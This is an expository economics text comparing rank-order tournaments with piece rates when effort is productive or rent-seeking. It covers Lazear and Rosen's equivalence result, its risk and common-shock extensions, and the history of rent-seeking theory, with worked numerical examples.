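# Rank-order tournaments versus piece rates when effort is rent-seeking

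## Piece rates, tournaments and effort spent on winning rents

A piece rate pays a worker a fixed amount for each unit of their own measured output, with or without a base wage. In a rank-order tournament, the employer fixes the prizes in advance and awards them by rank, so the winner's prize does not depend on the margin of victory. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared the two for work that produces something of value. The theory of rent-seeking, a separate branch of economics, deals with effort spent on obtaining things that already exist, such as a licence or a protected market. This section compares the two pay schemes when the effort is rent-seeking.

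Two salespeople work for a company that earns $100 on each sale before it pays them (the figures are illustrative). In a month, one makes 40 sales and the other makes 38. At a piece rate of $60 a sale, they earn $2,400 and $2,280. The company could instead promise $2,800 to whoever sells more and $1,880 to the other, for the same wage bill of $4,680. If they had made 60 and 20 sales, the piece rate would have paid them $3,600 and $1,200, but the prizes would still have been $2,800 and $1,880.

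Under the piece rate, an extra sale earns a worker $60 regardless of how the colleague is doing. In the tournament, it matters only because it improves the worker's odds of coming first. Suppose it raises those odds by five percentage points. The prize spread, the difference between the winner's and the loser's prize, is $920, so the extra sale is worth 5% of that, or $46. With a spread of $1,200, it would be worth $60, the same as under the piece rate.

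A worker's output depends on luck as well as effort. A salesperson decides how hard to work but not which customers happen to be buying, and the employer sees the sales but not the work. Similarly, Lazear and Rosen's worker chooses his average output, at a cost to himself, and chance moves his actual output above or below that average. Lazear and Rosen had in mind skills that people acquire early in a career, though "effort" is the usual shorthand. They remarked that salesmen typically earn piece rates because sales are easy to count, while corporate executives, whose output is hard to measure, compete for promotion.

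A tournament can also reward rent-seeking. Suppose a government will license one ferry company on a route, and the licence is worth $1 million to whichever of two firms wins it. Each firm hires lawyers and sends people to the capital to lobby. They may work as hard and as skilfully as any salesperson, but there will still be only one licence. If both firms double their lobbying, their odds of winning probably stay the same, and they just spend more.

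The $1 million is a rent, a gain that exists no matter who receives it and is not payment for producing it. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, call this a "privileged benefit". Rent-seeking is spending resources to obtain a rent without adding to what society has. A contest is any competition in which competitors spend resources they cannot recover to improve their chance of winning a prize or their share of it. The sales tournament and the fight for the licence are both contests. Dissipation is the total cost of the effort spent on winning a rent, as a share of that rent. If the two ferry firms each spend $250,000, dissipation is 50%.

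Economists usually assume that people in such contests are risk neutral and that their behaviour settles at a Nash equilibrium. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, so is indifferent between $500 for certain and a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. It can still leave everyone worse off than if they had cooperated. The two ferry firms would both gain by agreeing to halve their lobbying, but once they had agreed, each might gain by secretly spending a little more.

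Welfare here means total gains minus total costs, added up over everybody, so transfers cancel out. The $60 commission is a cost to the company and an equal gain to the salesperson, so a sale adds to welfare only its value minus the effort of making it. In the ferry case, the winner ends up $750,000 ahead and the loser $250,000 behind, a joint gain of $500,000. If the official had tossed a coin on the first day, the joint gain would have been the full $1 million, provided the two firms would run the ferry equally well.

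### Private return and social return

The private return to effort is what a little more of it brings to the person making it, and the social return is what it adds to everyone's combined gains before subtracting its cost. Pay creates the private return, so a company can give its staff reason to work harder by raising its piece rate from $60 to $80 a sale or doubling its prize spread. Neither change raises the social return, because the gain that buyer and seller get from a sale does not depend on how the salesperson is paid.

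In Lazear and Rosen's model, the two returns are equal. They write V for the value of a unit of output to the payer and r for the piece rate. Employers compete for workers, which pushes r up to V. (The company above could not go on keeping $40 of every $100, since others would bid for its staff.) They also assume a competitive product market, which makes V the unit's value to society too, or what they call the "social return". A worker who receives all of V therefore weighs his own cost against the benefit to society.

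A campaign that raises one ferry firm's chance of winning the licence by ten percentage points is worth $100,000 to that firm, but it lowers the rival's chance by the same amount, so the social return is zero. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) describes rent-seeking as spending that is the best choice for each contestant but a loss for society. This can happen even when every contestant is sensible and well informed.

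Much effort is partly productive and partly rent-seeking. Suppose the sales company earns $100 on a sale, but $70 of that is profit a competing supplier would otherwise have made from the same customer, so only $30 is new. The social value share, θ, is the fraction of the payer's gain from effort that is also a gain to society. It is 0.3 in this example, 1 for productive effort and 0 for pure rent-seeking.

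Economists disagree about how much of ordinary working life has a θ near zero. Tollison's *The economic theory of rent seeking* (2012) lists possible examples outside government, including competition for corporate promotion, competition for places at Harvard, and advertising that defends a firm's market share without enlarging the market. But he concludes that private competition does not generally carry rent-seeking costs, because children who practise basketball in the hope of a professional career gain health and fun, and Harvard's appeal pushes other universities to improve. Gordon Tullock, who started this line of research, wanted to reserve the term "rent-seeking" for lobbying government for privileges that reduce society's wealth, according to Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005). Hillman and Long use a wider definition and find rents in universities,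 where a friendship with a dean can be valuable. The wider definition seems more useful for comparing pay schemes, since an employee can spend a working week on pleasing the boss without a government being involved.

### The idea of rent-seeking up to 1975

The idea of rent-seeking grew out of small estimates of the cost of monopoly. When a monopolist raises the price, some customers stop buying, and nobody receives the gains those sales would have produced. Economists call this the deadweight loss. The remaining customers pay more, but the monopolist gains what they lose, so textbooks treated that part as a transfer and left it out of the cost. In 1954 Arnold Harberger estimated the deadweight loss from monopoly in the United States at about 0.1% of gross national product. Most studies of tariffs also found small losses. These results were awkward for economists, who had denounced monopolies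 and tariffs for generations. Tullock opened *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) with Robert Mundell's warning that unless economists re-examined the tools behind such studies, someone would conclude that economics had "ceased to be important".

Tullock answered by looking at the transfer. In a later memoir, *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), he illustrates the argument with numbers. A firm in a competitive industry makes almost no profit. As a monopolist it would make $100, and it can drive its rivals out for $99, so it spends the $99. Its accounts then show a profit of $1, and a statistician relying on them will conclude that monopoly hardly matters, although the firm used $99 worth of resources to get it. Tullock was most interested in the case where the firm spends the money on winning protection from the government.

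Theft was in the title of Tullock's paper because it is the clearest example. A burglar who takes $100 does not change total income, but burglars put time and tools into burglary, and householders spend money on locks. Hillman and Long add that the waste occurs before the theft, while rival thieves are still planning and nobody knows which of them will succeed. The theft itself only moves money around. The *American Economic Review* rejected the paper as wrong, and its referee advised Tullock to remove the section on theft before submitting it elsewhere. Two more journals rejected it, one of them because everybody supposedly knew it already. The *Western Economic Journal* accepted it and added the word "Theft" to the title. As far as Tullock could tell, nobody responded to the published paper.

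Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" seven years later, apparently without knowing of Tullock's article. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) studied import licences. India often issued them to manufacturers in proportion to their factories' capacity, so a firm with idle machines could still profit by building more to qualify for more licences. This could be rational even when the total number of licences was fixed and one firm's gain reduced the others' allocation. Where officials had discretion, firms moved their offices to the capital or gave jobs to officials' relatives. In Krueger's model, people leave farming to chase licences until the average reward for doing so falls to the farm wage. The quota holds imports constant while the harvest shrinks, so the country is poorer by roughly the value of the rents.

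Krueger estimated that rents in India were 7.3% of national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone in Turkey were about 15% of gross national product in 1968. Tollison reports these figures as wasted income, but Krueger was more careful. She estimated the size of the rents and inferred the spending to win them, and she wrote that the figures measure the waste "if one believes that there is competition for the rents".

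Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper that became a journal article the next year, made the inference an explicit assumption. In his example, ten risk-neutral firms with equal chances compete for a monopoly worth $1 million. Each spends $100,000, the value of a one-in-ten chance, so together they spend the whole million. The example assumes that anyone may compete for the monopoly, so the expected profit from trying is zero, and that the cost of competing does not rise as more people do it. It also suggests that the waste is hard to see because the losing firms do nine-tenths of the spending. Posner calculated that adding the transfer to Harberger's deadweight loss would raise the estimated loss from 0.1% of national product to about 3.4%. He did not trust the underlying data, which inferred monopoly prices from high profits and so would miss monopolies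 whose profits had been spent on obtaining them.

Posner also saw that the waste depends on how the authorities allocate the rent. American broadcasters spent heavily competing for television licences in formal hearings. An auction would allocate the same licences, but the bidders' money would go to the public and so count as a transfer. Tollison classes bribes as transfers too, but Krueger and Posner both argued that people spend real resources competing for posts that attract bribes. In Krueger's account, they may spend extra years in education or go through spells of unemployment while they wait for an appointment.

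Complete dissipation does not hold in general, as Hillman and Long note, but it was a convenient assumption because it let economists estimate the waste from the size of the rent. Tullock came to think that people spent much less on rent-seeking than one would predict from the value of the rents. In 1980 he published a model in which the dissipated share depends on the number of contestants and on how strongly extra spending improves the odds.

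### Effort and welfare as separate questions

Comparing piece rates with tournaments therefore means asking both which scheme induces more effort and which leaves society better off. When effort is productive, the answers can agree up to a point. Lazear and Rosen observe that an employer who offers too wide a spread between prizes induces excessive investment. Workers then put in more effort than the extra output is worth, and a competitor can hire them away with a narrower spread. When effort is pure rent-seeking, the answers conflict from the first hour, because every hour uses up labour and produces nothing. If two rules for awarding the same ferry licence induce different amounts of lobbying, the rule that induces more is worse for society.

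The popular summary of this research is that contests outperform piece rates. *The pros and cons of workplace tournaments*, an IZA World of Labor digest of the evidence, makes a milder claim in its subtitle, that tournaments "can outperform" piece rates and fixed wages. The digest ties this to "eliciting high effort" and warns of negative consequences for managers and workers. The claim is about how much effort people make and leaves open what that effort is worth to anyone else. A reader who takes "outperform" to mean "better for society" is assuming that θ is close to 1.

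The claim needs qualifying even as a claim about effort, because the ranking of the two schemes in the sales example depended on how generous the employer made each of them. The tournament gave a weaker incentive than the piece rate when the spread was $920 and an equal one when it was $1,200. Lazear and Rosen let competition between employers determine how generous each scheme is, and proved that risk-neutral workers then exert the same effort under both.

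## What Lazear and Rosen proved for risk-neutral workers

The proof needs only a simple description of work. A worker's output, q, is the sum of effort and luck:

q = μ + ε

Here μ is the average output the worker chooses. Luck, ε, has mean zero and standard deviation σ. An average output of μ costs the worker C(μ), and each extra unit costs more than the one before. The employer sells output for V a unit and observes q but not μ.

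Lazear and Rosen treat a whole career as one period, so luck is something like a talent for management that takes years to show. Unlike a salesperson's bad week, bad luck of this kind does not average out over time. It does average out across many workers, so a firm that employs many acts as if it were risk neutral.

### The piece rate

A worker who earns r for each unit expects to end up with rμ − C(μ). He raises μ until one more unit would cost him as much as it pays. Writing C'(μ) for the cost of that extra unit, his rule is

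C'(μ) = r

Luck doesn't affect how hard a risk-neutral worker chooses to work under a piece rate, because it changes his pay by the same amount whatever his effort. Competition for workers raises the piece rate r to V, the value of a unit of output, so he works until the cost of producing one more unit equals its value, C'(μ) = V.

Suppose V = 1 and C(μ) = μ²/2, as in one of Lazear and Rosen's numerical tables. The marginal cost is then μ, so the worker chooses μ = 1. He earns 1 on average and bears a cost of 0.5, for an average net gain of 0.5.

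### The two-worker tournament

Now two workers with identical costs compete for a winner's prize, W1, and a loser's prize, W2. If P is a worker's chance of winning, he expects

P × W1 + (1 − P) × W2 − C(μ)

As in the sales example, extra effort is worth the prize spread, W1 − W2, multiplied by the increase in his chance of winning.

How big is that increase? A worker wins if his lead in effort is larger than his rival's lead in luck. When both have chosen the same effort, a little more of it changes the result only if they would otherwise have finished almost level. The likelihood of such a near tie is g(0), the density at zero of the difference between the two workers' luck. Raising μ by a small amount raises the chance of winning by about g(0) times that amount, so each worker stops where

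C'(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0)

Both workers face the same equation and choose the same effort. Each then wins half the time, and luck alone determines the winner. Neither reduces his effort, because he would then lose more often than he won.

If luck follows a normal distribution, the difference between two workers' luck is also normal, with a standard deviation of σ√2, and its density at zero is

g(0) = 1/(2σ√π)

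(Scanned copies of the article garble this formula. *Rank Order Tournaments*, a set of Clemson University lecture notes on the paper, reports a typo in the published version and gives the formula as above.) With σ = 0.5, g(0) is 0.564. If a worker raises his effort from 1 to 1.1 while his rival stays at 1, his chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55.6%.

The prizes themselves come from competition between firms. The two workers together produce output worth 2Vμ on average, and firms bid for workers until the prizes add up to that amount:

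W1 + W2 = 2Vμ

The average prize is therefore Vμ, and each worker expects Vμ − C(μ). Workers go to the firm whose prizes make this sum largest, and it is largest where C'(μ) = V. That is the same condition as under the piece rate. Putting it into the workers' own rule gives the spread that competition produces:

W1 − W2 = V/g(0)

In the illustration the spread is 1/0.564, or 1.772. Effort is 1, so the prizes average 1, which makes them 1.886 and 0.114. The extra 0.1 of effort that raised a worker's chances by 5.6 percentage points is worth 5.6% of 1.772, or about 0.1, the same as a piece rate of 1 would have paid him for it.

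The spread between the prizes does not depend on the cost of effort. If training became more expensive, workers would train less and both prizes would fall by the same amount, so the spread would stay at 1.772. An employer running a tournament does need to know how much luck affects output, which a firm paying a piece rate can ignore.

The result also holds for larger groups. In their 1979 working paper, Lazear and Rosen worked through the case of three workers and found that only the gap between first and last prize affects effort. A little more effort raises a worker's chance of coming first by exactly as much as it lowers his chance of coming last, so his chance of coming second does not change. The firm can set the middle prize at any level, provided the three prizes add up to the value of the output.

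### What stops the spread from growing

Workers produce more when the spread is wider, but a firm should not necessarily widen it as far as it can. The table shows the illustration's results for firms that offer different spreads and pay out everything they earn.

| Prize spread | Winner's and loser's prizes | Effort, and average pay | Cost of effort | Left for each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
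| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.886 | 0.943 and 0.057 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1.772 | 1.886 and 0.114 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.659 | 2.829 and 0.171 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 |

A spread of zero is an ordinary hourly wage, as the Clemson notes point out, and in this model it gives workers no reason to work. At a spread of 2.659, workers produce 50% more than at 1.772 and their average pay rises by 0.5, but their cost of effort rises by 0.625. A rival firm can therefore attract all of them by offering the narrower spread, even though it pays a third less on average.

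A firm could still profit from a wider spread. Suppose it keeps its total prize money at 2 but gives all of it to the winner. The spread rises from 1.772 to 2, effort rises to 1.128, and the firm makes a profit of about 0.26 on each pair of workers. Each worker's net gain falls from 0.5 to 0.36. Together, the two workers lose more than the firm gains, so a competitor can return to the old spread, leave them better off and still make a profit. In Lazear and Rosen's account, this threat keeps employers from inducing excessive effort.

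The Clemson notes show that a single employer would choose the same prize spread as competing employers. Workers can still refuse to take part, so the employer has to cover the cost of their effort and doesn't want effort that costs more than it produces. But it keeps the whole surplus. In the illustration it would set prizes of 1.386 and −0.386, which leave workers with nothing on average after the cost of their effort and require the loser to pay the firm. Competition therefore determines who gets the surplus, while the efficient spread depends on someone having to compensate workers for their effort. An official awarding the ferry licence does not have to compensate the firms for their lobbying, and no rival official is offering the same licence for less lobbying.

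A tournament is vulnerable to collusion in a way that a piece rate is not. Once a firm has promised prizes of 1.886 and 0.114, the two workers could agree to do nothing. Each would then receive 1 on average without any effort, twice the usual net gain, and the firm would pay out 2 for output worth nothing on average. Workers on a piece rate would gain nothing from such an agreement. Lazear and Rosen rule it out by assuming that contestants do not communicate or collude, and that nobody knows who his opponent will be when he chooses his effort.

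### Prizes as a wage plus a gamble

The formulas for the two prizes can be rearranged as

W1 = Vμ + V/(2g(0))

W2 = Vμ − V/(2g(0))

Lazear and Rosen interpret the second term as an entrance fee. Each worker in the illustration earns the expected value of his output, which is 1, and puts 0.886 of it into a pot. The winner takes the pot of 1.772 and ends with 1.886, while the loser ends with 0.114. Each worker has an even chance of gaining or losing 0.886, so the gamble is fair and risk-neutral workers do not mind it.

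In other theories of employment, a worker posts a bond and works to get it back by performing satisfactorily. In the tournament, he also works to win his rival's money. Taken alone, this contest for the money is rent-seeking, because the total is the same whoever wins and each worker spends 0.5 trying to win it. The tournament is efficient because the effort that improves a worker's odds also produces output worth 1. If that effort produced nothing, the workers would be in the same position as the ferry firms.

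Lazear and Rosen used this reading to explain the pay of senior executives. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills can hardly have tripled that day. The raise makes sense as a prize, though it would be hard to explain if pay had to match what a person was producing at the time. The president's salary gives everyone below him a reason to acquire skills and work hard for years beforehand. On this view, a company could be right to pay its president more than he is currently worth to it.

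The example also shows that pay in a tournament matches output only on average. The two workers choose the same effort and have the same expected output, but their prizes always differ. Their actual outputs depend on luck, while the firm sets the prizes before they start work.

### A bonus for beating a fixed standard

The result does not require workers to compete with each other. Lazear and Rosen observe that an employer could instead set a target and pay more to anyone whose output exceeds it. The target gives workers the same kind of incentive as a contest with a colleague.

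Suppose that in the illustration the target is 1, which is also the output of an average worker. Extra effort now matters when the worker's own luck would have left him just short of the target. The density of his luck at zero is 0.798, so the employer needs a gap of only 1.253 between the two payments, 1.627 and 0.373, to produce effort of 1 again. The gap is smaller than in the tournament because a rival's luck no longer affects the worker's pay.

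The level of the target matters, although Lazear and Rosen say in a footnote that it does not, because the employer can adjust the payments to suit any level. If the target in the illustration is 1.5, no pair of payments will make a worker choose an effort of 1. A gap of 2.066 between the payments satisfies the equation, but the worker would then rather do almost nothing and accept the lower payment. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives* (1983), warn of this problem with demanding quotas. They also show that a fixed quota cannot produce the best level of effort when the productivity of effort varies in ways the worker can see and the employer cannot.

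For decades, economists studying tournaments paid little attention to such standards. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) combines one with a tournament, so that a worker must both outrank his colleagues and pass a minimum. It finds that an organiser who wants the most effort from a fixed budget should set the minimum at a mode of performance, a level around which results cluster. If luck is normally distributed, the only mode is the average performance. A little more effort is most likely to make a difference there, because more workers finish close to that level than to any other. But the organiser in this model cares only about total effort, whereas Lazear and Rosen's firms must also consider the burden of that effort on workers.

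### Why the tournament needs luck, but not too much

When luck matters less, near ties become more likely for workers of equal effort, so g(0) rises and a smaller spread is enough. But if luck matters too little, a worker does better by making no effort. If σ in the illustration falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the spread falls to 0.354, and the prizes are 1.177 and 0.823. A worker who puts in the expected effort of 1 earns 1 on average at a cost of 0.5, for a net payoff of 0.5. If he makes no effort, he will almost certainly lose, but he still collects 0.823 and has no costs, so he ends up with more than if he had worked.

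Both workers doing nothing is not an equilibrium either, because if one is idle, the other can make himself almost certain to win with a small effort. There is then no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning no pair of definite effort levels from which neither worker wants to move. In the illustration this happens when σ falls below about 0.29. Lazear and Rosen noted that "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor", and assumed from then on that an equilibrium exists.

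Workers might randomise between working hard and hardly working. Nalebuff and Stiglitz find that with two contestants the outcome can still be fairly close to the best one. As the number of contestants grows, competition intensifies until it eliminates the whole surplus, much as in Posner's example of ten firms chasing a monopoly. They also find that in large groups a penalty for the worst performer works better than a prize for the best, because an idle worker gives up only a small chance of the top prize but becomes much more likely to come last.

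Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, consider earlier results on when the equilibrium exists very limited. They provide general conditions, which mainly require luck to be dispersed enough given the cost of effort. Models usually just assume that a worker's expected gain, plotted against his effort, rises to one peak and curves downward throughout. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) still describes this as a standard assumption in models of the Lazear and Rosen type. The illustration with σ = 0.5 satisfies it.

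A lot of luck creates a different problem, because the loser may have to pay the firm. The theorem implies that effort stays the same however large σ is, because the firm widens the prize spread to compensate. A question in the Clemson notes is how this can still be true as σ approaches infinity. It is true algebraically, but widening the spread lowers the losing prize, which in the illustration turns negative once σ passes 0.564. With σ = 1, the prizes are 2.772 and −0.772, so the loser owes the firm money after a career of work. A piece rate can also leave a worker owing money, if his output is negative, but with σ = 1 that would happen about 16% of the time, compared with 50% in the tournament. If workers cannot pay, the tournament in this example works as the theorem describes only when σ is between about 0.29 and 0.56.

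### Equality, and what it assumes about V

Lazear and Rosen proved that piece rates and tournaments are equally good when workers are risk-neutral. Under either scheme, a worker chooses the effort at which C'(μ) = V and expects the same net gain. Green and Stokey (1983) restate the theorem in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, saying that the piece rate, the fixed standard and the tournament all overcome the employer's inability to see effort, at no cost, by making the workers bear all the risk.

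This result has understandably been read as a claim that tournaments are better, since Lazear and Rosen's first paragraph describes competitive lotteries as "often efficient and sometimes superior" to more familiar schemes. The word "sometimes" refers to cases elsewhere in the paper, where workers are risk averse or rank is cheaper to observe than output. The Clemson notes derive the equality correctly and then state that tournaments are superior if workers are risk averse, although Lazear and Rosen found cases in which such workers prefer the piece rate.

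The efficiency result also assumes that V is the value of output to society as well as to the firm. If part of V were a competitor's loss, firms would still bid r up to V and set the spread at V/g(0). Workers would make the same effort as before under both schemes, which would be more than is efficient for society.

Economists have raised this doubt about the executive example. After Lazear died in November 2020, the Kent Clark Center, which polls panels of leading economists, asked 79 of them whether large executive salaries are more a "prize" for the effort of reaching the top than a reflection of current contribution. Weighted by confidence, 56% agreed, 33% were uncertain and 11% disagreed. Daron Acemoglu agreed but cautioned that the effort is often unproductive, citing networking, bending rules and taking credit for other people's work. Richard Thaler called the salary "a prize for campaigning",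 plus some luck, and said it did not equal value created. Both comments are compatible with the algebra of the tournament. A large prize can make vice-presidents work very hard for years, but shareholders and society gain only to the extent that the work is valuable to them.

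## When a tournament has the advantage over a piece rate

Lazear and Rosen's equality holds when workers are risk neutral, measuring output costs nothing and firms can set all payments freely. If any of these conditions fails, an employer may have a reason to prefer one scheme. The reasons for preferring a tournament concern how much effort the employer gets for a given sum, so they apply whether or not that effort benefits society.

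### Rank can be cheaper to observe than output

A piece rate requires a number for each worker's output, while a tournament requires only a ranking. Drawing on the theory of measurement, Lazear and Rosen point out that ranking takes less information, because a ranking can always be derived from numbers but not the other way around. A director may be sure that one manager did better than another without being able to put a dollar figure on what either contributed.

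Lazear and Rosen's main example is the chief executive. A chief executive's output is their effect on the whole company's profits, but a company can't put every candidate in the job to measure it. Instead it compares how the candidates do in lower positions, much as a teacher grades a class. Lazear and Rosen argue that tests of this kind can only rank people.

O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984) point out in *Economic Contests* that ranking takes especially little work when there are only one or two top prizes. A judge looking for the best essay does not have to read the weak ones carefully, and an employer can skim a pile of résumés and study only the strongest. Paying every essayist by quality would require assessing the worst essay as carefully as the best.

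Ranking has no such advantage where output is easy to count, as with sales. A firm also doesn't have to pay by rank just because its customers care about rank. Racegoers want to know which horse won and how close the finish was, but Lazear and Rosen note that the track could pay the horses by speed instead of by rank: "Both methods would induce them to run fast."

Cheap rankings are often inaccurate. For risk-neutral workers, errors in the ranking have the same effect as luck, and the firm can offset them with a wider prize spread. O'Keeffe and colleagues let the employer choose how closely to monitor workers. They find that the best tournament involves some imprecision even if monitoring costs nothing, since a tournament needs luck to work. When pay differences are small, as among typists, the employer needs a fairly exact count of what each worker produces. When the prize is as large as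 a promotion to an important corporate post, the employer needs a big random element to stop candidates from overworking, and can add it by making fewer spot checks or relying on general impressions.

### Luck that all workers share

So far each worker's luck has been independent of everyone else's. A common shock is luck that raises or lowers the output of all workers alike. It could be a recession, or it could be an error in measurement, such as a supervisor who marks everybody harshly or a counting machine that runs too fast. If η is the common shock, a worker's output becomes

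q = μ + η + ε

Under a piece rate, the worker's pay rises and falls with η. In a tournament it does not, because adding the same amount to both workers' outputs cannot change which is larger. The tournament does, however, expose each worker to the rival's luck. If τ² is the variance of the common shock, the relevant variances in Lazear and Rosen's account are

piece rate: σ² + τ²

tournament: 2σ²

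The tournament has less noise than the piece rate if the luck workers share varies more than their individual luck (τ² > σ²).

Risk-neutral workers do not mind either kind of noise. Risk-averse workers care how much their pay varies, and in a tournament even a narrow loser misses out on the whole prize spread. In the illustration with V = 1 and σ = 0.5, the prizes are 1.886 and 0.114, so pay has a standard deviation of 0.886. Under a piece rate of 1 with no common shock, the standard deviation is only 0.5. The common shock would need a standard deviation of about 0.73 to make the piece rate as risky as the tournament. More generally, if luck is normal and effort is the same under both schemes, the variance of tournament pay is πσ²V². The tournament is then less risky only if τ² is more than about 2.14 times σ².

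A firm can also remove the common shock without a tournament. Suppose it pays each worker a base wage of 1 plus the difference between his output and a colleague's. An extra unit of output still earns him 1, so his incentive is the same as under the piece rate. The common shock cancels out, and the standard deviation of his pay is 0.707, which is less than in the tournament. The comparison of 2σ² with σ² + τ² is exact for this scheme. But the firm must be able to measure the gap between the two workers' output, so common shocks are a stronger reason to use a tournament when the firm can observe only rank.

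Green and Stokey studied the same problem but let the individual contract depend on a worker's own output in any way. The employer is risk neutral and the workers are risk averse. Green and Stokey guarantee workers the same minimum expected utility under both schemes and ask which one leaves the employer with more.

If there is no common shock, the best individual contract beats any tournament that gets workers to make an effort. The proof converts such a tournament into a better individual contract. For each output a worker might produce, the employer calculates the chance that it would come first, second and so on if everyone made the expected effort. The employer then averages the utility of the corresponding prizes, weighted by those chances, and sets the pay for that output to provide the same utility. The worker expects the same utility as before at every level of output, so he makes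 the same effort and is just as well off. Because he is risk averse and his pay no longer depends on his rivals' luck, the employer can give him that utility with a lower average payment.

A tournament is more profitable for the employer than the best individual contract if the common shock is diffuse enough, meaning spread over such a wide range that no part of the range is very likely. A worker's output is then almost useless as evidence of effort, so the best individual contract is a flat payment, which gives no incentive. The shock does not affect the tournament, so the employer's profit from it stays the same. Green and Stokey prove that a sufficiently diffuse shock gives the tournament the advantage for any group of two or more workers, but they do not show how diffuse the shock has to be in a typical workplace.

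The size of the group also matters. Salespeople in one region, for example, have sales that depend partly on local conditions, a common shock that head office cannot see. With two salespeople, one may come first because the other was unlucky. With several hundred, individual luck largely averages out, and a person's rank is a very accurate guide to how much he would have sold in normal conditions. As the group grows, the profit from the best tournament therefore approaches what the employer would earn if he could observe the common shock directly. For any given distribution of the shock, a large enough group makes the tournament at least as good as the best individual contract, and usually better.

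An employer running a tournament also doesn't need to know the distribution of the common shock, because the best prizes don't depend on it. This is useful in a new or changing business. O'Keeffe and colleagues describe a new firm that knows what salary will attract junior executives but not how much to expect from them. If it guesses wrong, a piece rate could pay the executives far too much, or much less than they could earn elsewhere. With fixed prizes, the firm knows its wage bill in advance, and the executives know the most and the least they can receive.

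Rank discards information about how far apart workers finished, and Green and Stokey do not regard tournaments as the best contracts in general. They cite Bengt Holmström's finding that, in a similar setting, the best contracts can depend on just the worker's own output and the group's average.

### Workers who dislike risk

If there is no common shock, the only difference risk aversion makes is that workers dislike the variation in their pay. Lazear and Rosen let the firm respond by combining a base wage with a lower piece rate. Under this arrangement the worker still stops where C'(μ) = r, but competing firms now offer an r below V, since he will accept lower average pay in return for steadier pay. He therefore works less than a risk-neutral worker would. In a tournament, firms narrow the prize spread for the same reason. (Two contestants could not insure each other by agreeing to share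 the prizes, because neither would then have any reason to work.)

How much less they work depends on s, the worker's absolute risk aversion, which measures how strongly he dislikes a gamble of a given size. It also depends on C'', the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. With normal luck, Lazear and Rosen's approximations are

piece rate: C'(μ) = V/(1 + sC''σ²)

tournament: C'(μ) = V/(1 + πsC''σ²)

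If s is zero, both give V, the risk-neutral answer. Otherwise effort is lower in the tournament. The tournament formula has an extra π because, for the same effort, tournament pay has π times the variance of piece-rate pay, so insuring workers weakens their incentives more.

Suppose that in the illustration, again with σ = 0.5, workers have s = 1 at every income. Such a worker would pay about 0.12 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses him 0.5. The best piece rate falls from 1 to 0.8, and effort falls with it. After the cost of effort, the worker is as well off as if he received 0.4 for certain. In the best tournament, effort is only about 0.50 (the approximation gives 0.56), and he is as well off as if he received 0.27 for certain. A risk-neutral worker would get 0.5 under either scheme.

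This kind of risk aversion, which does not change with income, is called constant absolute risk aversion. Lazear and Rosen report that workers with this risk aversion prefer the piece rate for every value of σ when luck is normally distributed and costs are quadratic. When luck matters a great deal, pay varies less in the tournament than under the piece rate, but only because the firm has cut the prize spread so far. Workers lose more from the lower average pay than they gain from the steadier pay.

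Lazear and Rosen found cases on the other side by assuming that people mind a given gamble less when they are richer. Their workers have some income from elsewhere, either 100 or 25, in a model where average pay from work is about 1. These are the results they printed for σ² = 1:

| Other income | Effort, piece rate | Effort, tournament | Expected utility, piece rate | Expected utility, tournament |
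|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9950 | 0.9846 | 5.012100 | 5.012295 |
| 25 | 0.9807 | 0.9419 | 2.524237 | 2.523437 |

The richer workers prefer the tournament here, although they work less hard in it, and the poorer ones prefer the piece rate. Lazear and Rosen attribute this to two effects of prizes on pay. Prizes rule out the very low and very high pay that a piece rate allows, but they also leave half of the workers well below the average, which people with little other income mind more. Lazear and Rosen suggest that richer people might therefore choose jobs with prizes and poorer people jobs with piece rates.

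The differences are very small, though, and the piece-rate figures appear to contain a numerical error. In the first row, a worker's average income after the cost of effort is 100.5. The stated utility function gives a certain income of that amount a utility of 5.012484. The risk in the piece rate lowers this by about 0.00006, to 5.012423, which is still higher than the tournament's figure. The printed piece-rate utilities are all about 0.006% too low. That is roughly the chance that normally distributed luck falls more than four standard deviations from its mean, so perhaps the calculation left those cases out. With the correction, the piece rate gives higher utility than the tournament in every row, including the four where the printed table shows the opposite.

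Under other preferences or distributions of luck, workers might still choose a tournament over a simple piece rate. Green and Stokey's proof does not exclude this, since it concerns the best individual contract, which may not be linear. But in these examples risk aversion alone favours the piece rate, and the common shock would have to be sizeable for a tournament to do better.

### A fixed budget and no other payments

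The claim that contests produce more effort is easiest to defend when the employer has a fixed budget and cannot pay a base wage or charge an entry fee. For example, an employer might have a budget of 2 and two risk-neutral workers, each with a cost of μ²/2 for effort μ.

Under a piece rate of r, each worker chooses an effort of r and so earns r² on average. Two workers cost 2r², so a budget of 2 allows a piece rate of 1, and each worker's effort is 1. If the employer instead gives the whole budget to the winner, the prize spread is 2 and each worker chooses

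μ = 2g(0)

With σ = 0.5, the tournament produces about 13% more effort than the piece rate for the same money. With σ = 1, it produces about 44% less. The two produce equal effort when σ is about 0.564. As σ falls below that level, effort in the tournament rises, until at about 0.40 the cost of the workers' effort nearly equals their expected winnings. Below about 0.40, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium.

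The tournament can do better because a piece rate pays for every unit, including the first ones, which cost the worker little. In the illustration, a worker on the piece rate earns 1 for effort that costs him 0.5. A worker competing for the single prize at σ = 0.5 also earns 1 on average, but his effort costs him 0.637. In a footnote about monopsonists (employers who face little competition for workers), O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest that a contest may let such an employer take some or all of the surplus that a uniform piece rate would leave to its workers.

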